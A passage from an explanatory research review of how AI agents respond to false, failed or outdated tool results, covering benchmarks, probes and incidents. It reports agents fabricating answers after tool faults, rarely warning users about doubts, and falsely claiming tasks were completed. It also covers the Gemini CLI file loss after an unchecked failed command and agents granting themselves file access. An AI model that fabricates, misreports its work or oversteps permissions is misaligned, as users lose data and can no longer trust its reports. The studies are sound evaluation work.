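In most of these runs, the Qwen models had the correct value in their reasoning and still reported the false one. The GPT figures are not comparable, because OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning. The judge model that labelled the conflicts also counted doubts about rounding or formatting, so the Qwen figures probably overstate how often the models suspected that the value itself was wrong.

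The table leaves out the runs in which the agent resisted the false value, so it doesn't show how often suspicion fails to change an answer. Qwen3-235B-Think adopted the false value in 173 of 900 runs and mentioned a conflict in 166 of those. If it also mentioned a conflict in all of the other 727 runs, it adopted the false value in 19% of the runs in which it was suspicious. That is the minimum, and the true share could be much higher. For Qwen3-30B-Think, the minimum is 36%. Suspicion may therefore have led the larger model to reject the false value most of the time.

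Agents that adopted false values rarely told the user about any doubts. Across the search and code tasks, 4.2% of answers that adopted a false value contained a warning. The rate falls to 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of the search runs where it adopted a false value. In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), small open models never acknowledged a conflict in 120 answers that followed a false tool result. The standard prompts in the search and code tasks didn't ask for warnings, so the rates for those tasks show how often agents volunteer a warning, not whether they can give one when asked.

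Even an agent that reports a problem may continue the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a model that told the user a required word-counting tool was missing, then completed the later steps anyway. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may keep acting when the decisive evidence is missing, and that a conflicting claim from the person making the request affects them more than missing evidence does.

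### What a probe shows

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of suspicion inside three open models. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for one group of cases and low for another.

The team recorded each model's activations just after the first code output came back. For each model, they trained a probe to tell corrupted outputs from correct ones, using only runs in which the model accepted the output. They then tested the probes on problems not used in training. Given one corrupted case and one correct case, the probes scored the corrupted one higher 99.3 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

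This shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model has identified an output as wrong. Corrupted outputs also look different as text. Multiplying by an arbitrary factor can turn a short sum into a long string of digits, and reversing the sign gives negative answers to types of problem that only had positive ones. The mix of problems differs too, because models accepted false logarithms more often than false sums. A probe can use all of these differences even if the model doesn't.

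Other probes have misled researchers in this way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but differences in task format explained the entire result. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes can also score highly on control tasks with random labels.

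To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter its activations and see whether its answer changes. When Yang and colleagues did this, the effect varied with the model and how strongly they altered the activations. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found activations in a Llama model that encode whether it judges a proposed answer to be valid. Shifting these activations left the model's decision effectively unchanged, but the corresponding shift in a Gemma model changed its answer.

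Kawada and Kellis also tested whether 12 open models use answers that they can recognize as invalid. In some trials, a model saw a problem and a proposed answer and had to judge whether the answer was valid. In others, the same answer arrived as a tool result or a remark from the user while the model was solving the problem. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. But a model that can check an answer on request may never do so when nobody asks, so the models may have adopted these answers without suspecting them.

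### The same number from a user

Agents might trust a false value because a tool returned it, or because they trust anything in their prompt. Yang and colleagues tested this by presenting plausible errors to six models as a tool result, as information from the user, or under the heading "Context".

| Source of the error | Tool result | From the user | Under a heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
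| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The presentation made little difference to adoption rates for search results and summaries, apart from a modest rise when search results appeared under a heading. For arithmetic, the models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers from the code tool and almost none of those from the user.

The test doesn't isolate whether models trust a number more because it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions also differ in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. The standard prompt for the code task told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, while the prompt without a tool told them to solve it themselves. In the search test, the models that received information from the user were given the prompt without a tool. If the arithmetic test did the same, those models were told to do their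 own working. The models with the tool had also written the program that produced the number, and could run it again and get the same wrong result.

Other studies find smaller or less consistent effects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), most models followed a false answer nearly as often when the user said a lookup tool had returned it as when they called the tool themselves. When Varlamov and colleagues presented false values as retrieved passages instead of tool results, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B repeated them fell by 35 percentage points and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell by 11, but there was no clear change in three other models.

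### When deferring is reasonable

Tools are usually right, so an agent that rejected every result it disagreed with would often be wrong. Kawada and Kellis use Bayes' rule to work out how much a tool's answer should count. Suppose the agent favours one answer and the tool returns another. Then

odds of the tool's answer against the agent's = odds before × *r* / ((1 − *r*) × *m*)

where *r* is the probability that the tool is right and *m* is the probability that a wrong result would take this particular value.

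For example, suppose that before seeing the tool's result, an agent gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and the answer the tool will return a 1% chance. If the tool is right 95% of the time and one in ten of its errors give this same answer, the odds are (0.01 / 0.90) × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.1), or about 2.1 to 1 in favour of the tool. The agent should accept the result despite its initial confidence in its own answer. If the tool were right only 80% of the time, the odds would be about 0.44 to 1, and the agent should keep its own answer.

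A real Python interpreter is right far more than 95% of the time, so a model that gets 90% of calculations right without it should believe the interpreter in nearly every disagreement. Some of the overrides in the code task reflect this sensible trust, applied to a tool that had unusually been sabotaged. The interpreter's usual reliability doesn't justify an agent naming "11" as chancellor or accepting a negative result for a power of a positive number.

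Models adjust their trust in a tool to some extent. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they followed a tool more often as its stated accuracy rose. But Kawada and Kellis found that models give too little weight to their prior beliefs. Bayes' rule uses the prior odds unchanged, which is a power of 1, but in arithmetic tests on nine models the best-fitting power was between 0.20 and 0.65. At a power of 0.4, a model that favours its own answer by 100 to 1 acts as if the odds were only about 6 to 1, and much weaker evidence from the tool can then change its answer.

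The models were also more likely to accept a tool's error when it was one they tended to make themselves. A tool that makes the same mistakes as the model calling it can therefore do more harm than another tool with the same error rate.

### When a bad tool is worse than none

The value of a tool also depends on how well the agent would do without it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could search a small encyclopaedia. Depending on the condition, searches returned relevant pages, misleading paragraphs from other pages, or no evidence. The prompt and the available actions stayed the same. On HotpotQA, the agents answered questions that require facts from several pages, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. On FEVER, they judged whether claims were supported, scored by accuracy.

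| Task and model | Correct pages | No evidence | Misleading paragraphs | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |

In every row, the misleading tool left the agent worse off than having no evidence. The last column is calculated from the other three using a formula from Kawada and Kellis:

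break-even reliability = (no evidence − misleading) / (correct − misleading)

Assuming that a tool either works or misleads throughout a task, an agent does better with the tool than without it only if the tool works on a large enough share of tasks. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B can answer so few questions from memory that a tool is worth using even if it works on only 7% of tasks. GPT-4o can answer many of the questions from memory, so the tool must work on at least 79% of tasks.

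The agents may have scored low without believing what they read. Most of the misleading paragraphs were off-topic rather than false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps when it received them, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out. It knew enough to score 52.7 but didn't fall back on that knowledge.

Results that looked more relevant were also harmful. When searches returned only related but unhelpful pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. It scored 39.1 when only the first search misled it and later ones worked, so most of the damage came from faults that persisted. In a small test on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 14% with a calculator whose results were off by about 10%, 52% with no calculator, and 83% with a working one.

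Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when its first step contained more expressions of uncertainty. Misleading evidence could have caused both the doubt and the failures, but the finding does show that expressing doubt doesn't necessarily protect an agent from failure.

### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a graph neural network as a tool for sorting scientific papers into 40 subjects. The network classifies each paper using its citation links to others. The researchers introduced no faults, but the network was often wrong. Agents built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the same answer as the network about 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 98 to 99% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

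The tool could also return a score indicating when the network was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the 7-billion-parameter model called the tool only once, for the network's answer rather than the score. The prompt told agents to consult their tools before answering, which may explain why they called the network but not why they copied its answer.

Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more, which lowers their accuracy. They compare the agent with a hypothetical chooser that, for each paper, picks the best answer in hindsight from three agents, one with the network, one that can look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, and one with no tool. At 7 billion parameters, the chooser is 12 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the agent.

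But the agent with the network couldn't look up neighbouring papers, so its only alternative was its own reading of the paper. Depending on the group of papers, a model without tools was right 16 to 42% of the time and the network 30 to 71%. Copying the network worked better than ignoring it in every group. Models that deferred less also did worse. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the network on 53% and 60% of papers and scored 32% and 36%, compared with 49% for the network alone. Part of the increase in deference with model size may be small models learning to use a good tool.

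Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results. GPT-5.4-mini adopted fewer plausible errors than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano from all three tools: 72% against 83% in search, 24% against 41% from the sub-agent, and 49% against 60% in code. There were exceptions. In the code task, for example, GPT-OSS-120B adopted 58% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B adopted 55%.

These findings can both be true because the two studies measure different things and cover different model sizes. Agreement with a tool includes cases where the tool is right, while adoption counts only false results. Below about 3 billion parameters, a larger model may mainly get better at using what a tool returns. Well above that size, it may know more of the answers and be better able to contradict a false result.

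Varlamov and colleagues used 542 factual questions to test whether models accept correct tool results and reject wrong ones. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct tool result in 86 to 93% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer only 6.5 to 17.1% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better on both measures, at 96% and 21%, although it was also from a newer generation.

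## When a tool fails, do agents report it or make up an answer?

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, asked a coding agent to reorganise a folder and lost the files in it. The agent was Gemini CLI, a Google tool that runs commands on the user's computer. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the sequence of events, based on Gupta's own account:

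1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one.
2. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the files into the folder that didn't exist.
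5. Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent failed to recover the files and told him that it had lost them.

According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, the agent first told Gupta where the files were, but he couldn't find them there. The agent later wrote that mkdir had "likely failed silently". By Gupta's analysis, it never checked that the new folder existed, which would have taken one command.

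How the files disappeared is disputed. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when it is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, so each file overwrote the previous one until only the last was left. But he wrote this analysis with AI help and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, commenters objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name, and that no file with the new name appears in the agent's log. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* also presents its account only as something Gupta reported.

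### Four agents and nine kinds of fault

Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents report a failure and how often they give a wrong answer instead. They ran agents in a sandbox with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The minimum number of tool calls needed for each of the 30 tasks ranged from two to seven. Every task had a known correct answer and a second route to it if the first failed. The team tested four agents, running each task three times with every applicable kind of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers against the correct ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

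| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often, but when they didn't reach the correct answer, Haiku gave a wrong one about half the time, while DeepSeek usually gave none. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its answers after a fault. The honest-failure rates may make the weaker agents look more honest than they are, because a run that ended without any answer also counted as honest.

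The kind of fault also made a large difference.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
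| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low, because agents received good data in nearly a third of the 324 runs. In 17 runs the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. However, the rate also includes some ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong sum of correct figures, which raise it. The paper gives no fabrication rate for runs without faults, but the 6.1% for locked databases suggests that such mistakes explain only a small part of the 38.3%.

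Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. But fault type accounts for only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variance comes from something else. The conclusion also depends heavily on one type of fault, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1 to 16.4%, a narrower range than the 5.5 to 25.9% across the four agents.

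The recovery rate for denied permissions was very low partly because the sandbox stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Outside a sandbox, an agent that grants itself access to a locked file may be breaking a rule that someone set on purpose, so it is sometimes better for the agent to report that it failed.

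### Accepting bad data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the fabrications to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives and bases its answer on that data. An alternative explanation is that agents make up answers under pressure, after repeated attempts have failed.

The best test of this explanation varied only what the broken tool returned. On 27 tasks, the same call returned partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable.

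| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a denial more than halved the fabrication rate, which supports the team's explanation. The rate of honest failure hardly changed. Agents that received a denial gave more correct answers, presumably because they looked for the data elsewhere. In the main experiment, by contrast, denied permissions led to honest failure 78.1% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that a real file permission blocks every tool that tries to open the file, while the denial in this test came from one tool and left the others working.

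The effect also varied between agents. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it returned a denial. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%. Accepting bad data can't be the main reason Llama fabricated answers, because it did so almost as often when the tool returned no data.

The evidence from retries is weaker. With persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This gap is partly due to the type of fault. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so those runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. For denied permissions and missing logins alone, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried.

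Kaynar and colleagues also found that the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of the 609 runs with a partial or malformed data fault. They take this as a sign that the agents accepted what they received, but the 609 runs include the 84 in which the fault changed nothing. An agent that doubts a result may also check it without repeating the call, for instance by counting the rows in the table.

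When Kaynar and colleagues had the same agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so honest failures fell from 37% to 29%. Reasoning did not help the agents recover, but it did make them more likely to give no answer instead of a wrong one. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than instruct models, but those trials compared different models, so the Kaynar result is better evidence of what reasoning does.

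Finally, the team added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never give a value that no tool had returned. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction helped mainly with loud faults, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6% for denied permissions and from 13% to 7% for missing logins. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. An external checker that the team built also helped least with partial data.

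### Inventing a value and summarising bad data

The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue had added up the rows it received, but an agent that gives a figure after a tool denies it access has no basis for that figure unless it found other data. Kaynar and colleagues count both answers as fabrications because their grader compares only the final answer with the truth. They first tried to sort runs by behaviour, with categories such as fabrication and drifting from the goal, but two judge models agreed on the category in only 67% of runs. The same models agreed on 94% of the simpler grades.

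The two errors need different remedies. A checker can catch an invented figure by searching for it in what the tools returned. The $32,000 would pass that test because it follows from the rows the agent received. Catching it requires knowing something about what the tool should have returned, such as the number of rows.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what agents do when they have almost nothing to summarise. Each question asked for one exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance or the stock level of a product. The agent had to call the only tool available, and the tool returned an unusable result however often the agent tried. Suppose the question is about a balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok". The team would sort the possible responses as follows:

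- In an *honest report*, the agent gives no balance and explains that the service returned something unreadable.
- In an *unfaithful refusal*, it gives no balance but blames a rule or limitation that doesn't exist, for instance by claiming that it can't look up balances.
- In a *hedged* response, it gives a value and warns that the value may be wrong.
- In a *fabrication*, it gives a value without a warning. The value may be an invented sum of money, or "#Zx!!" itself.

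The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model judged the responses. The table gives the combined share of fabrications and unfaithful refusals, with 86 questions for each kind of failure. The first column is for a prompt with no instructions about tool results, and the second is for a prompt with an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | No instruction | Told to use the tool's value |
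|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The model almost always reported the failure when there was an explicit error. When there wasn't, it gave false or unsupported responses to 19% of questions on average under the second prompt. Sethi and colleagues tested three other models on the same questions, and all three fabricated answers more often, by 6 to 17 percentage points, when instructed to use the tool's value.

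Truncated data led to the most fabrications in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment but the fewest of any silent fault in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the response ended before the requested value, so the gap was visible. Kaynar and colleagues' tool returned some of the rows, which an agent could add up to get a plausible total. The risk of fabrication seems to depend on how usable the remaining data look rather than on how much is missing.

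The 45.3% for redacted values also needs caution because it includes responses that just repeat the placeholder. A person who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" will probably realise that something is wrong, but a program might pass the text on to the next step without detecting the problem. The published rates combine repeated placeholders with invented values, so they don't show how often the model made something up.

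Unfaithful refusals were rare, with only one in the 688 responses under the second prompt. Reports of failure can still be false. ITPro recounted another incident from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's database and told him it couldn't be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

Hedged responses were even rarer, with the judge finding only one among 5,111. When the model passed along an unusable value, it almost never added a warning, much like the agents in Yang and colleagues' study that adopted false results.

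Sethi and colleagues suspect that models make up answers when a tool fails because their prompts give them no alternative to answering. They examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found no instructions for handling a failed tool. They then added an instruction to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before each answer. The combined rate of fabrications and unfaithful refusals fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Asking the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Adding the status line instruction to the prompts of three of the frameworks also cut the rate by half to four-fifths.

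These results don't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject usable tool output in normal use. Every question in the benchmark came with an unusable result, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The instruction also named several of the faults in the test, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text. It would help less when a tool returns a plausible but wrong number.

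### Claims that a task is done

Gemini CLI made a different kind of mistake by telling its user it had carried out an action when it hadn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it by comparing the agent's claim of completion with the system's actual state. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

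The three studies would therefore classify the same behaviour differently.

| What the agent does | Kaynar and colleagues | Sethi and colleagues | Advani |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong number that no tool returned | Fabrication | Fabrication | Not measured |
| Correctly adds up incomplete data | Fabrication | Not tested | Not measured |
| Blames a rule that doesn't exist | Honest failure | Unfaithful refusal | Honest failure |
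| Falsely says that it completed an action | Honest failure, if it states no result | Not tested | False success |

Advani analysed records of agents working on two existing benchmarks and did not break any tools, so the failures come mostly from the agents' own mistakes. The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani used word patterns in the last message to classify 36% of the failures as false success and 44% as honest failure, and left the rest as ambiguous. A human check of 200 classified cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

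The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricate more without written reasoning. The two findings are compatible because an agent can use reasoning either to question a result or to justify it. Advani's finding about reasoning comes from a single model with an unusually high rate, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are worse in general.

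The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. Some agents record in a database whether they succeeded, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. These agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o, recorded success 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times (71%). They recorded failure 454 times and were right every time.

False success was much rarer in the telecoms tasks, at 3% of failures compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. There, the simulated customer can also see and change the device's state, so it can contradict an agent that wrongly says a problem is fixed. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims, but notes that one set of tasks isn't enough to separate its effect from other differences.

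These cases are hard to spot from the conversation alone. Advani asked five language models to judge from transcripts whether agents had completed their tasks. The best judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in the transcripts did better, at about 83% on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

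## What happens when observations, memories or tool knowledge are out of date?

A stale value is hard to recognise because it looks the same as it did when it was correct. For example, a note listing a meeting in Room A doesn't change when the meeting moves to Room B. An agent could detect the error from a newer reading, or from the note's date and some idea of how often meetings move. A robot's observations can go stale in a fraction of a second, while a language-model agent's notes may stay correct for months.

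### Acting on a delayed observation

In an ordinary decision process, the agent observes the current state *s*(*t*) and takes an action *a*(*t*), and the probabilities of the next state depend only on those two. In a delayed decision process, the agent observes *s*(*t* − *τ*), the state *τ* steps ago, but its action still affects the world as it is now. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, describe a common remedy, which is to give the agent a longer input:

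*x*(*t*) = [*s*(*t* − *τ*), *a*(*t* − *τ*), *a*(*t* − *τ* + 1), …, *a*(*t* − 1)]

This input, *x*(*t*), contains the last state the agent saw and every action it has taken since. If the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, it can work forward from that state to the present. When the world is partly random, it gets probabilities for the possible current states instead of a single state. Observations from before *s*(*t* − *τ*) couldn't improve those probabilities, because a state already contains everything about the past that affects the future. The delayed problem therefore becomes an ordinary one with *x*(*t*) as its state.

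Suppose a cart moves along a track. At each step, its position increases by its speed, and then the controller's action changes the speed. At step 10, the controller receives a reading from step 8, which shows the cart at 20 cm, moving at 3 cm per step. The controller has braked twice since then.

| Step | Position | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 cm | 3 | −1 |
| 9 | 23 cm | 2 | −2 |
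| 10 | 25 cm | 0 | to be chosen |

The cart has already stopped at 25 cm. A controller that treated the delayed reading as current would brake by another 3 and send the cart backwards. If the two actions had been +1 and 0, the cart would now be at 27 cm and moving at 4 cm per step, but the reading would be the same. No rule that uses only the delayed reading can be right in both cases.

The number of possible values for the longer input grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions, a two-step delay allows 25 action sequences for every state, and a ten-step delay allows almost 10 million. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

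A network may also fail to learn to use past actions when they are added to its input. López and Cruz trained agents with the SAC algorithm on eight simulated tasks with delays of 0 to 16 steps, and scored them from 0 (no better than random actions) to 1. Adding past actions raised the score from 0.18 to 0.81 on swinging up a pendulum and from 0.51 to 0.86 on reaching with an arm. On four other tasks, the score stayed below 0.05 with or without them. A fall ends the episode in all four, so agents that fall early may get too little experience to learn how to use the past actions.

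### When the delay varies

An agent can't calculate how many actions to apply if the delay is unknown. If the cart's controller treated its reading as one step old, it would apply only the last action and place the cart at 23 cm, moving at 1 cm per step. A timestamp on each reading lets the agent calculate the delay, provided the sensor's clock matches the controller's.

Variable delays can also deliver readings out of order. If every reading shows the whole state, the agent can use the newest and ignore older ones that arrive later. But a single camera image shows where an object is, not how fast it is moving, so a late image may still add missing information. In Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, the agent stores recent readings with their timestamps and uses a learned world model to predict the missing ones. When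 a missing reading arrives, the agent recomputes its estimate from the time the reading was taken.

The team tested this on four simulated robot-arm tasks with 50-step episodes and delays of about 20 steps. An agent that treated its latest image as current pressed a button in 12% of attempts and reached a target in 25%. The agent with the world model succeeded in 91% and 100%. With delays of only 0 to 5 steps, the simpler agent did about as well as the one with the world model on three of the four tasks. The longer delays hardly varied, so the large differences reflect the length of the delays more than their unpredictability.

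Purves and Liò tested unpredictable delays. Their controllers balanced a simulated pole on a cart, with the simulation on one computer and the controller on another. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 500, before the pole fell.

| Training | No network | Ethernet, 2 ms delay | Wi-Fi, 30 ms | Degraded Wi-Fi, 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
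| Constant 50 ms delay | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Varying delay and lost messages | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

The degraded network also lost 10% of messages, and its delay varied widely around the average. Purves and Liò conclude that variation and lost messages reduce performance more than a constant delay does. Their evidence is weak, because the constant delay in training was shorter than the average delay on the degraded network. A second experiment, apparently with the same constant-delay training, scored 275 instead of 218. The controller trained without delay lasted only 288 steps even over an Ethernet cable with almost no delay, so something besides the network probably reduced its performance. Training with realistic delays still helped a lot on every real network.

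### Robots that think while the world moves

A large robot model acts on stale observations because the world changes while the model computes. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm put a bowl on a plate that moved at 10 cm per second. With 100 milliseconds of computing time, π0.5's success rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5%. The plate moves 1 cm in that time, a third of the error that the task tolerates. But the arm also stopped while it waited for each new set of movements, which made it fall behind the plate. *RAVEL* (2026) removes the effect of these stops by pausing the simulation while the model computes. Success on its moving-object tasks still fell from 46.9% to 31.1% when the images were eight steps old instead of two.

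Even when nothing else moves, the robot's own movement makes its images out of date. *Homeward* (2026) found that robot policies' success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old. A plan made from a position the arm has already left repeats movements the arm has already made. Policies that used the paper's method for correcting camera images lost more, 38 to 70 points. When the robots held still for the same quarter of a second instead, success changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points on two groups of tasks. Waiting for a fresh observation therefore has little effect on success in a still scene, but it can lower success when the target is moving.

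Taking new observations more often only sometimes helps. When computing took 50 milliseconds, Wen and colleagues raised success with a faster-moving plate from 51.5% to 70.0% by updating the plan at every step while the arm kept moving. But in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), policies succeeded in 21.6% of episodes when they carried out each plan in full, 24.1% when they took a new observation halfway through, and 19.2% when they took one after an eighth of the plan. Frequent changes of plan can make a robot's movements less smooth, which may cancel the benefit of fresher images.

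### Stale memories

Language-model agents often keep notes between conversations, such as a user's usual airline. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters handled outdated notes in 300 scenarios, each with three possible answers. In half the scenarios, the note was the only evidence. In the other half, the prompt also gave the current value as an authoritative tool would report it. The table shows how often the models chose the outdated value.

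| Evidence in the prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated note only | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated and correct values both in memory | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Current value from a tool, plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Current value from a tool, outdated note made to look new | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

In the first row, the models had nothing better than the note to go on, and the test didn't let them look up the current value or ask the user, so the 92 to 100% isn't evidence of poor judgement. The second row is more informative because the two smaller models often chose the outdated value even with the correct one beside it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this kind of failure state drift and notes that better retrieval can't fix it, since the current fact is already in the model's context.

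The larger models ignored a plain outdated note but were the most easily misled by a false date. Across many combinations of cues, dating the outdated note later than the current value made the two larger models follow it 52 to 56 percentage points more often, and the two smaller ones 15 to 26 points more often. A date one day newer was enough. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a wrong one affected them more. A memory system could accidentally create false dates by stamping a note with the day it last copied or summarised it, instead of the day the fact was known to be true.

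### Outdated conclusions passed to another agent

When one agent delegates a task to another, it may pass on its whole conversation, including conclusions it has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gave sub-agents adding and counting tasks that they could solve from the raw data. In one condition, the sub-agents also received the correct conclusion and 32 copies of an outdated one. The last column compares their accuracy with that of sub-agents given only the raw data.

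| Model | Accuracy with raw data only | Followed the outdated conclusion | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 45% | 0 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 51% | −19 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 3% | +15 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 2% | +13 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 0% | +20 points |

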